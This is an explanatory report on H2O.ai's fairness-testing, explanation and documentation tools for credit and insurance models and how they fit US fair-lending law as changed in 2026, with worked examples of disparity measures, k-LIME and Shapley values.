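# H2O.ai's tools for fairness testing, adverse action reasons and model documentation in banking and insurance

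## H2O.ai's tools and the rules for lenders and insurers

H2O.ai is a California company that makes software for machine learning, the practice of fitting predictive models to past data. Its open-source library, H2O-3, gives programmers standard algorithms for training models on large datasets. Driverless AI, a commercial product launched in 2017, automates much of the programmer's work. The user supplies a table of past cases and names the column to predict, and the software constructs new input variables, tries many models and returns the best it finds. Banks can use either product to estimate the chance that an applicant will default, and insurers to estimate the chance of a claim. Driverless AI had charts for explaining its models from early on. By summer 2019 it also had disparate impact analysis (DIA), a report that compares a model's results between demographic groups. Around the same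 time, H2O.ai added the tool now named AutoDoc, which writes an editable document on how the software built and tested a model. H2O-3 gained fairness functions later.

The company presented these additions as help in complying with US law. Guruswamy (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in AI/ML Models with Disparate Impact Analysis*, a post on H2O.ai's own site, said that such analysis and model documentation "may be required" under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. That was imprecise even in 2019. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report data about their mortgage applications, which outsiders can then search for signs of discrimination. The other two acts forbid discrimination without prescribing any particular analysis. Lenders ran the analysis to find problems before a regulator or a plaintiff did.

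### The basic concepts

Guruswamy's worked example uses records of credit card customers at a Taiwanese bank and a Driverless AI model that predicts who will miss next month's payment. Guruswamy removed the columns for sex, education, age and marital status before training the model. The DIA report then checked the model's predictions against those columns. The model passed the checks for sex but failed for marital status, although it never had access to that column.

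A protected group is people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race or sex. US credit law does not include education, which Guruswamy removed as "protected data", among these characteristics. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of such a characteristic, for example by charging unmarried applicants more. Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies the same neutral-looking practice to everyone, but the practice harms one group more and the lender cannot justify it. Deleting the sensitive columns guards against the most obvious kind of disparate treatment but does little about disparate impact, because the remaining columns may contain much of the same information.

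The post also suggests that firms outside heavily regulated industries could put the protected columns back into the model to narrow the gap. A US lender that did this with race or sex would replace a possible disparate-impact problem with a disparate-treatment one. For lenders, Guruswamy recommends the more cautious approach of trying several models under different settings and picking the one that scores best across the groups.

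Adverse action is the legal term for a decision that goes against a credit applicant or customer, such as refusing a loan or cutting an existing credit line. The lender must give reasons for such a decision. Model risk is the potential for harm, mainly financial, from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. For example, a bank could lose money in a recession if its model for predicting defaults was trained on data from good years.

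Many of the models in question are gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions (has this customer missed more than two payments?) and gives each resulting bin a number. One small tree predicts badly, so boosting adds many of them in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain. In symbols,

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η · h_m(x),

where x is the applicant's data, F_{m−1} is the model so far, h_m is the new tree and η is a small number that keeps any single tree from dominating. In a default model the running total is a log-odds score, which a fixed formula converts into a probability. After several hundred trees the model is usually accurate and nobody can read it directly.

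The model may also have learned patterns that make no sense. If only a handful of past customers had missed exactly four payments, and most of them happened to repay, an unrestricted model could rate four missed payments as safer than three. A monotonic constraint prevents this. The user declares that predicted risk must never fall as missed payments increase, all else being equal, and the training procedure rejects any split that would break the rule. Guruswamy advises setting the "interpretability" dial in Driverless AI to 7 or above, which makes the software build constrained models. The constraint also matters legally, because a lender would struggle to defend refusing an applicant for having missed too few payments.

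### Fair-lending law before 2026

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of rights under consumer credit law. The Act covers business credit as well as consumer credit. Its central provision prohibits discriminating against an applicant "on the basis of" any of these grounds.

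The idea that effects alone could count as discrimination came in through Regulation B, the Federal Reserve Board's detailed rules under the Act. In 1977 the Board added a note that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one the Supreme Court had used for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Board cited two congressional committee reports. In the Senate report, from 1976, the committee said that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

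Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a practice with a disproportionately negative impact on a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless some less disparate means could reasonably meet that need equally well. Another comment applied this test to credit scoring systems, where neutral factors in a score could be challenged. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) kept the wording when it took over Regulation B in 2011. DIA is relevant to the first step of the test, disproportionate impact, and Guruswamy's advice to compare several models is relevant to the last, whether a less disparate means exists.

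The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages, home-equity loans and other credit tied to a dwelling. Unlike ECOA, it protects disability and family status but not age or marital status. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. A mortgage model therefore has to satisfy both statutes, while a model for credit cards or car loans normally falls under ECOA alone, a difference that became important in 2026.

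### The 2026 rule

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed amending Regulation B and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), came out on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. It replaces the effects test with a statement that the Act does not provide for one.

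Under the new commentary, neutral criteria still break the law where they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and the lender designed or applied them with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a group. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the final version also expanded the commentary on credit scoring systems. Under the current regulation, a gap between groups in a DIA report is not a violation in itself, but it can point to an input that acts as a stand-in for race or sex. A lender that kept such an input on purpose would have a disparate-treatment problem.

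The CFPB bases its case for the change mainly on ECOA's text. It says the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the bureau's account, the Court examines each anti-discrimination statute separately, looking for language about the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset. The Court found such language in the employment, age-discrimination and housing statutes, but the bureau finds none in ECOA and argues that committee reports cannot substitute for it. The bureau also worries that lenders afraid of liability will start weighing race when they design their policies, which the Act exists to prevent, and that uncertainty about group effects will discourage them from using cheaper or newer methods. It mentions constitutional doubts about disparate-impact liability but does not resolve them.

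*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, takes the opposing view. It argues that the Court treated the wording "on the basis of" favourably in *Griggs*, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it drafted the Act. The Justice Department and seven other federal bodies jointly endorsed disparate-impact claims under ECOA in 1994, and Congress has amended the Act several times without changing the effects test. Many commenters who opposed the proposal also argued that a test that does not depend on intent becomes more necessary as lenders rely more on complex automated models, a point that bears directly on software like H2O.ai's.

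The bureau seems to have the stronger argument on the text. The employment statute covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and ECOA's central provision has no such phrase. The critics have a stronger case on history. In 2015 the Court gave weight to Congress having amended the Fair Housing Act when every federal appeals court to consider the question had accepted disparate-impact claims. Whether ECOA has a comparable record is disputed, since the bureau maintains that no court has squarely decided whether ECOA allows such claims.

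### Where the law stands now

No court had blocked or upheld the rule by the end of October 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May, arguing that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the bureau skipped required steps and answered objections inadequately, and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue it. As NCLC points out, the Alliance did not ask for temporary relief, so the rule took effect on schedule. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed another challenge in Massachusetts, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which is counsel in the case.

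A borrower can also bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA and ask the judge to reject the bureau's reading. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether they will agree with the bureau. The Act allows five years to sue, which is long enough for the law to change again during the life of a model. It also protects a lender that followed an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. For a card or car-loan model, federal exposure is therefore probably small for now. Federal agencies are unlikely to add to it, since the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce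 disparate impact*.

Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but an agency cannot repeal the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, which interprets the Act itself to allow these claims.

State law fills part of the gap for other kinds of credit. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that disparate impact may be unlawful there. Maryland added discriminatory effect to its fair housing law in May 2026. In September, fourteen state attorneys general affirmed in guidance that civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key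 Antidiscrimination Protections*).

New Jersey has gone furthest, according to its opponents. Its Division on Civil Rights adopted a full disparate-impact regulation in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to overturn it on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026) summarises the complaint in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association says a challenger may rely on state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. It also says that in housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory method would have achieved its purpose. The association argues that this pushes lenders toward race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when Romero wrote, and this description of the rule comes from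 a plaintiff. If it is accurate, a clean DIA report would give a New Jersey lender limited assurance, because DIA compares only the people in the lender's own data.

Lenders that run the test voluntarily may not be able to keep the results private. Regulation B gives them a privilege for certain self-tests, but its commentary excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files, and a disparate impact analysis (DIA) report on past applicants amounts to that.

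The duty to give reasons for a refusal did not change in 2026. NCLC lists adverse action notices among the parts of Regulation B that the rule did not amend, and the CFPB's summary page, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still includes them. The Act itself also imposes the duty, so the CFPB could not abolish it by regulation.

The states regulate insurance underwriting. It isn't covered by ECOA, which governs creditors, or by SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, which addressed banks. Colorado passed a law in 2021 that forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. Its insurance division issued governance rules for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to private car and health insurers in October 2025. The division also drafted a rule in 2023 under which life insurers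 would run statistical tests using estimates of each applicant's race. In other states, the main text is a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted in December 2023. Under it, insurers should keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, covering testing for unfair discrimination and oversight of outside vendors. The bulletin applies only in states whose regulators issue it, and about half the states had done so by 2025.

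For lenders, the three tasks that H2O.ai's tools support now stand as follows.

| Task | Main rule behind it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test outcomes between groups | ECOA and Regulation B's effects test; Fair Housing Act; state law | Effects test gone from Regulation B since 21 July 2026, with two lawsuits against the change; disparate-impact claims still available for housing credit and in some states |
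| Explain refusals | ECOA and Regulation B's adverse action notices | In force, unchanged by the 2026 rule |
| Document and validate the model | Federal Reserve guidance SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 replaced it in 2026 |

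## Testing a credit model for unequal outcomes between groups

To run a disparate impact analysis (DIA), a lender needs a trained model and a table of people whose group it knows. Mortgage lenders have such a table because federal rules require them to record applicants' race and sex. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (Hall, Cox and colleagues, 2021) notes that other lenders may not collect race. Lenders without this data have to estimate it, usually from surnames and addresses, and errors in the estimates carry over into the test.

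### Running the analysis in Driverless AI

H2O.ai documents the procedure in its manual for Driverless AI, on a page called *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, and demonstrates it in a tutorial on credit card default. The user works through these steps:

1. Choose the group variable, such as sex. It can be a column that the model never saw, which is how Guruswamy found a gap by marital status.
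2. Choose the reference group, against which the software compares every other group. The tutorial recommends the group that the analyst suspects of getting better treatment.
3. Set the cut-off, the predicted probability at which the model's answer becomes a yes. In the tutorial the software used the value that maximised F1, a score that balances missed defaults against false alarms. A lender should use the cut-off it will actually lend by, since the gap between groups changes with it.
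4. Set the thresholds for an acceptable ratio. The defaults are 0.8, from the four-fifths rule, and its reciprocal, 1.25.
5. Read the results in three tables: group metrics, group disparity and group parity.

The group metrics come from counting the model's right and wrong predictions. In a model that predicts default, a "positive" is a customer predicted to default, and a "negative" is one predicted to repay. True positives (tp) default as predicted, while false positives (fp) repay. True negatives (tn) repay as predicted, while false negatives (fn) default. The false positive rate, for example, is fp / (fp + tn), the share of repaying customers whom the model wrongly predicted would default.

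The disparity table divides each group's rate by the reference group's rate. The parity table marks each ratio "true" if it lies between the thresholds and "false" otherwise. The manual lists ten rates, and the software applies the same thresholds to the ratios for all of them. A group passes overall only if all its ratios pass, and the model passes only if every group does. With so many checks, failures are common, and a failure means little until the user knows which ratio caused it.

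### Three measures of a gap

The manual also defines three summary measures, which analysts used in employment and lending cases long before machine learning. The control group in these formulas is the reference group.

AIR = P(favourable | protected group) / P(favourable | control group)

ME = 100 × [P(favourable | control group) − P(favourable | protected group)]

SMD = (average outcome of protected group − average outcome of control group) / σ

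The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the ratio of two groups' approval rates, and the marginal effect (ME), which H2O.ai's manual calls "marginal error", is the gap between those rates in percentage points. The same ME can correspond to different AIRs. If a lender approves 20% of men and 10% of women, the ME is 10 and the AIR is 0.5. If it approves 95% of men and 85% of women, the ME is still 10 but the AIR is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule.

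The standardised mean difference (SMD) suits numerical outcomes such as interest rates or insurance premiums. It is the difference between two groups' average outcomes, divided by σ, the standard deviation of the outcome. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Analysts compute σ in several ways, such as over everyone or over only the two groups being compared, so a report should state which was used.

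### Which way the ratio points

The "Adverse Impact" column in the DIA table gives the share of a group that the model labels positive, (tp + fp) / (tp + fp + tn + fn). Users can easily mistake the ratio of one group's share to another's for the AIR. When positive means default, a ratio below 1 favours the group, whereas an AIR below 1 means the group is disfavoured, because the AIR counts good outcomes. H2O.ai adds to the risk of confusion by writing the favourable outcome in its AIR formula as ŷ = 1, the value that a model that predicts default normally gives to predicted defaulters.

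H2O.ai's tutorial misreads its own fairness result. It uses the records of 30,000 Taiwanese card holders, the same kind of data as in Guruswamy's post, but leaves sex, age, education and marital status in the model for demonstration. The model predicted default for women 0.83 times as often as for men, the reference group. Among customers who paid their bills, it wrongly predicted default for women 0.756 times as often as for men. Because this ratio of false positive rates was below the 0.8 threshold, the model failed the check for women, and the tutorial concludes that it is fair only to men and has an adverse impact on women, even though women were wrongly flagged less often. It later notes that the gap may benefit women and lead to more false alarms for men, but does not revise its conclusion.

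Converting to AIR shows that women get the favourable outcome more often than men. If the model flags a share u of men, it flags 0.83u of women, so the women's AIR is (1 − 0.83u) / (1 − u), which is above 1 for any u between 0 and 1. If the model flagged 12% of men, for instance, the AIR would be about 1.02. Anyone using DIA on a default model should do this conversion, taking each group's favourable rate as 1 minus its "Adverse Impact".

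### Changing one person's sex or marital status

Driverless AI also has a what-if test called sensitivity analysis, in which the user edits a value and the model scores the case again. The tutorial's author starts with a married, college-educated woman who the model predicts will pay. Lowering her education level and changing her marital status to single doesn't change the prediction. Similar edits to other customers' data don't change any predictions either, and the author concludes that the demographic columns did not cause the disparity.

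This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. An edit can shift one customer's score without moving it across the cut-off, but the same shift could change the outcome for someone closer to the cut-off. The test also holds every other column fixed, so it cannot detect inputs that stand in for sex or marital status. For example, a later model in the tutorial had no demographic columns, yet its DIA summaries still showed disparities by education and marital status. Editing a customer's marital status would not change that model's score, because the model does not use it.

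The what-if test is good at finding direct use of a sensitive column, which DIA can miss. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data, although gender influenced one of them and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. DIA would return the same figures for both, but the model influenced by gender would be a disparate-treatment problem for a US lender.

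### The 2020 mortgage study

*A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models* (Gill, Hall and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest published example of these measures on US lending data. Three of its four authors worked at H2O.ai. The team trained models on 160,338 mortgages sampled from the 2018 federal disclosure data and tested them on another 39,662. The models predicted whether a loan was high-priced, meaning that its annual rate was at least 1.5 percentage points above an estimate for similar loans. The ten inputs included income, property value and the ratio of the loan to that value. The team counted a predicted probability of 0.20 or less as the favourable outcome.

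The study first measured how much predictive performance is lost by using a model that people can check. It compared ordinary boosted trees with trees under monotonic constraints, and an ordinary neural network with an "explainable" one whose restricted structure lets people plot what each part does. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-priced loan above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The constrained trees scored 0.814, against 0.828 for the ordinary trees, and the explainable network scored 0.868, against 0.871 for the ordinary network. Both losses are much smaller than the gap of about 0.05 between the constrained trees and the explainable network.

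The authors then tested the two restricted models for gaps between groups:

| Model | Comparison | AIR | ME (points) | SMD | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained trees | Black / white | 0.776 | 18.3 | 0.628 | 2.10 |
| Constrained trees | Women / men | 0.948 | 4.1 | 0.084 | 1.15 |
| Explainable network | Black / white | 0.743 | 21.4 | 0.621 | 2.45 |
| Explainable network | Women / men | 0.955 | 3.6 | 0.105 | 1.21 |

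The underlying rates for the constrained trees can be calculated from the AIR and the ME. If white borrowers have a favourable rate of c, Black borrowers have a rate of 0.776c, and the difference is 0.183. So 0.224c = 0.183, which makes c about 82% and the rate for Black borrowers about 63%. The unfavourable rates are therefore about 18% and 37%, a ratio of 2.0. The AIR of 0.776 is just below the four-fifths threshold, but the DIA disparity table would show 2.0 for the same model, far above the upper limit of 1.25, because "positive" here means high-priced.

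Comparing the models by ratios alone can also mislead. The network has a worse false positive ratio for Black borrowers than the trees, 2.45 against 2.10, but it wrongly flagged fewer of them. Among Black borrowers whose loans were not high-priced, the network flagged 29.5% and the trees flagged 31.5%. The network's ratio is higher because the false positive rate for white borrowers fell further, from 15.0% under the trees to 12.0%. However, the network flagged slightly more Black borrowers in total, about 38% by the same arithmetic. Gill and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated data and call the choice of the fairer model a policy question.

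The data cover only loans that lenders made, and the models were trained to predict what those lenders charged, so these figures do not show how any lender's approval model would perform. If past prices were unfair to some borrowers, an accurate model would reproduce that unfairness.

### Where the four-fifths rule came from

The 0.8 threshold comes from hiring, and Regulation B does not mention it. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the threshold to California guidance from 1972. They cite an account that the drafters chose it as a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The drafters wanted a quick screen because enforcement staff could not run statistical tests. Federal agencies put the rule into their employment guidelines in 1978 and explained soon afterwards that it was "not intended as a legal definition".

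Watkins and Chen object that software makers treat the four-fifths rule, a screening ratio, as a whole legal analysis. A plaintiff has to choose a relevant population for comparison, show a statistical disparity and link it to a particular practice before a court considers business need and less disparate alternatives. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and in 2021 a federal court decided that an employer could not defeat a claim just by satisfying the rule. Watkins and Chen criticise several toolkit makers, including H2O.ai. They object to Guruswamy's post for implying that regulators apply the threshold to public policy decisions in general, and for recommending the analysis especially for intentional discrimination, when disparate impact does not depend on intent.

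In the mortgage study, the gap between Black and white borrowers under the constrained trees is about 22 standard errors by the usual formula for comparing two proportions, and the gap between women and men is about 7. Courts commonly treat a gap of about 2 as significant. The women's AIR of 0.948 easily passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. In large datasets even trivial gaps are statistically significant, so analysts also need a standard for how large a gap matters, and the four-fifths rule is a crude one. Gill and colleagues doubt that it is relevant to measures other than AIR, but DIA applies it to all ten rates by default.

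### Searching for a less disparate model

When a model shows a gap between groups, the lender can look for another model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. Such a model often exists because many different models fit the same data almost equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) infers from this that accuracy and fairness need not always conflict, and reports that several federal and state regulators had told firms to search for such models. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), some courts have put the burden of a "reasonable search" on the defendant. After the 2026 rule, that burden matters mainly for mortgages and in some states.

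H2O-3, the company's open-source library, automates such a search. In a documentation example that uses mortgage data from the same 2018 source, the user names the protected columns (race and sex), the reference group (white men) and the favourable outcome (a loan that is not high-priced). Requiring the user to name the favourable outcome removes the ambiguity that caused a problem in the card-default tutorial.

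The software first scores each input on how much it helps the prediction and on how much information it adds beyond what race and sex already carry. It then trains models on subsets of the inputs, 84 models in this example, and calculates an AIR for every combination of race and sex. A significance test marks the gaps that chance is unlikely to explain. For each model the software reports the lowest AIR among those significant gaps, and it picks out the models that no other beats on both AUC and this figure:

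| Model | Inputs | AUC | Lowest significant AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of several models | 7 | 0.851 | 0.766 |
| Boosted trees | 7 | 0.846 | 0.776 |
| Boosted trees | 6 | 0.844 | 0.796 |
| Boosted trees | 7 | 0.843 | 0.799 |
| Boosted trees | 5 | 0.837 | 0.807 |

Only the last model passes the four-fifths rule, and its AUC is about 0.013 lower than that of the most accurate model. The example's label for it, "potentially fair", is suitably cautious. Its AIR of 0.807 is for Black women. The test data include 884 of them, which gives the ratio a standard error of about 0.02, so the true value could easily be below 0.8. The same test data were also used both to choose the model and to report its result, and the best of 84 models will tend to look better on those data than on new applicants. A lender should check the chosen model on data not used in the search.

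The result also depends on the reference group. The original employment rule compares each group with the group with the highest rate. Here Asian men had a favourable rate of 93%, compared with 85% for white men. Measured against Asian men, Black women have an AIR of 0.74, so the model fails.

### What group averages hide

Comparing groups by sex or race alone can miss a larger disparity between subgroups. The group counts in the H2O-3 example give an AIR of 0.99 for women against men and 0.84 for Black borrowers against white borrowers. Both pass by a much wider margin than the 0.807 for Black women against white men. DIA compares groups on one variable at a time, so a Driverless AI user would need to build a combined column of race and sex to see the larger disparity.

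H2O.ai also warns in its manual that group averages may miss "local discrimination", especially in complex models without constraints, which can treat two people very differently because of small differences in their data. For example, a model could refuse most self-employed women but approve salaried women too generously, leaving the overall AIR at exactly 1. The company therefore recommends DIA mainly for constrained models, which behave more predictably from one applicant to the next. However, constraints do not close gaps between groups, and the AIR in the mortgage study was still 0.776.

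### Which remedies a lender can use

Researchers have proposed many ways to shrink a gap found by a test. Some give certain training cases more weight, some change the training algorithm, and others adjust the predictions. Many of these methods use each person's group membership. Hall and colleagues consider such methods unlikely to be acceptable in US lending because they arguably amount to disparate treatment, even when the aim is a fairer decision.

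Hall et al. and Gill et al. both favour choosing among several models, as Guruswamy did, and would vary the inputs as well as the settings. Gill et al. say regulators may also accept training methods that penalise discriminatory patterns without using group data. In an example from Hall et al., an automated search found several lending models that kept the original's performance and had less disparate impact, without using protected-class information. H2O-3's search is harder to classify because the models it trains do not receive race or sex, but the software uses both to rank the inputs. A lender worried about claims of race-conscious design would want legal advice before relying on that ranking.

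Hall and colleagues also warn against choosing a model by its error rates alone, and they name Driverless AI among the products that emphasise such rates. Courts and regulators have generally looked at the gap in favourable outcomes between groups, and a model with more equal error rates can have a wider gap. The warning is somewhat more credible because one of the authors worked at H2O.ai and the company's manual refers readers to the paper. For a lender, this makes AIR and ME the first figures to read, with the error rates as a check on which groups the model's mistakes affect.

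*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what lenders do in practice, based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending unit. Lenders typically begin by rating a model's risk, with closer scrutiny for models that directly affect consumers. Staff then check whether each input has an intuitive link to creditworthiness and whether it correlates closely with a protected characteristic. One interviewee described green, yellow and red lists of variables. Only the riskiest models, such as those for approval and pricing, undergo the kind of outcome test that DIA performs.

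Beyond this common core, Black and colleagues found that lenders vary widely in how they test for discrimination and search for alternatives. They identify examinations by regulators as the main reason lenders do this work. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, so lenders that tested mainly to satisfy federal examiners may now test less.

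## Giving a refused applicant the reasons

A US lender that refuses a completed application has 30 days from receiving it to tell the applicant. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, lists what the adverse action notice must contain: the action taken, the lender's name and address, a standard paragraph on ECOA, and the federal agency that oversees the lender. The notice must also either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If it doesn't give reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

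A lender cannot simply write that the applicant's score was too low or that the application fell short of its internal standards. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even one that looks odd to the applicant, such as "age of automobile". It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help.

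### How a lender may choose the reasons

The commentary's advice on choosing reasons fits traditional scorecards, which award points for each factor and add them up. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the principal reasons. A lender may also use any other method that produces "substantially similar" results.

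The choice of comparison group can change which reason ranks first. Suppose an applicant gets 15 points for length of credit history and 20 for recent credit inquiries. If applicants who narrowly passed average 25 and 35, inquiries rank first, with a shortfall of 15 points against 10. If all applicants average 40 and 38, credit history ranks first, with a shortfall of 25 against 18. The lender could lawfully use either ranking.

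Boosted trees do not assign points to each factor, so a lender that uses them needs a way to divide a prediction among its inputs. Driverless AI offers k-LIME and Shapley values for this.

### The withdrawn circulars and other notice rules

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said a lender could not excuse a failure to comply by pointing to technology too complicated or opaque to understand, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the bureau told lenders using AI not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons were inaccurate. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

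The bureau withdrew its clearest statements about AI, but lenders' duty did not change. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the bureau withdrew 67 documents at once without questioning their content, and may reinstate some. The 2023 circular's main point also appears in the regulation's own appendix, the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. A lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on the form if it did not use that factor. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

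The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender or insurer to notify the applicant when it relies on a credit bureau's report to refuse them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* lists the notice's main contents, including the bureau's contact details and the consumer's rights to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score and up to four key factors behind it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. Those factors explain the score, so disclosing them does not satisfy the ECOA duty to explain the lender's own decision.

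From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data the AI used to deny a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) explains that a lender can add the required information about the automated system to its federal notice instead of sending a second one. The state has since adopted detailed rules, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

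### k-LIME and its worked example

k-LIME is a variant of LIME, a 2016 technique that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar cases. LIME invents the similar cases by altering the original one, whereas k-LIME uses groups of real cases from the training data. *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, from H2O.ai's manual, describes the procedure:

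1. The software sorts the training cases into clusters of similar people. With more than six inputs, it normally clusters on only the most important ones.
2. In each cluster it fits a linear model to the complex model's predictions, not to what the borrowers actually did. It picks the number of clusters that gives the highest R², the share of the variation in those predictions that the linear models reproduce. For clusters of fewer than 20 cases it uses one linear model fitted to everyone.
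3. It multiplies each coefficient in the applicant's cluster by the applicant's own value for that input.
4. It ranks the products, which H2O.ai calls reason codes.

The manual's example is an applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 30, a credit score of 600 and savings of 1,000. The complex model predicts a 0.85 chance of default, and the linear model gives

0.1 + 0.01 × 30 + 0.0005 × 600 + 0.0002 × 1,000 = 0.9.

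H2O.ai names debt ratio and credit score as the two largest reasons, at 0.3 each, followed by savings at 0.2. However, each product measures the applicant's distance from zero, and no real applicant has a credit score of zero. The regulation's accepted methods compare the applicant with other applicants. The last two columns below do this with a made-up reference applicant:

| Input | Applicant | Coefficient | Product | Reference applicant | Contribution compared with the reference |
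|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 20 | +0.10 |
| Credit score | 600 | 0.0005 | 0.30 | 700 | −0.05 |
| Savings | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.20 | 1,000 | 0 |

Only the debt ratio now counts against the applicant. The credit score, previously a joint first reason, now counts in the applicant's favour because its coefficient is positive, meaning that a higher score raises the predicted risk. The savings coefficient has the same problem. A reviewer should question both before anyone drafts a notice. The complex model may have learned a pattern that makes no sense, which a monotonic constraint would prevent. Alternatively, the linear model may have split the effect of correlated inputs badly among them, which can happen even when the complex model is sound.

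H2O.ai considers the explanation reasonable because its coefficients add up to 0.9, which is close to the predicted risk of 0.85. But many other sets of coefficients would also add up to 0.9, so the match doesn't show that the individual coefficients are right. The manual also explains the same applicant's result by removing one input at a time. Without the debt ratio, the predicted risk rises from 0.85 to 0.99, so by this method the ratio was helping the applicant. Without the credit score it falls to 0.73, and without savings to 0.82. The software then discards the signs of these changes and rescales them, which ranks the debt ratio first with an importance of 1. A lender that copied this ranking into a notice would give the debt ratio as its main reason for refusal, even though it was the only factor that lowered the predicted risk.

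H2O.ai advises users to check the fit before relying on k-LIME, by looking at the plot of k-LIME's predictions against the complex model's, the R² in the applicant's cluster and the accuracy of k-LIME's prediction for that applicant. Where the linear models fit badly, it suggests removing inputs one at a time instead, though it acknowledges that this method has no comparable error measure. The software also runs this method on another stand-in model, a random forest trained to imitate the complex model.

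### Shapley values and the even split

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a credit model, imagine starting from the average output and revealing the applicant's inputs one at a time. Each input gets the change in output when it is revealed, averaged over every possible order. For input i out of n,

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

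where S runs over every set of the other inputs and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The values add up exactly:

model output = average output + φ_1 + … + φ_n.

For a yes-or-no target such as default, Driverless AI does this sum in log-odds. If the average output is −1.39 (a 20% risk) and an applicant's output is 1.73 (an 85% risk), the applicant's Shapley values must total the difference, 3.12. To get exact sums, the user has to turn off a time-saving approximation that the software uses by default.

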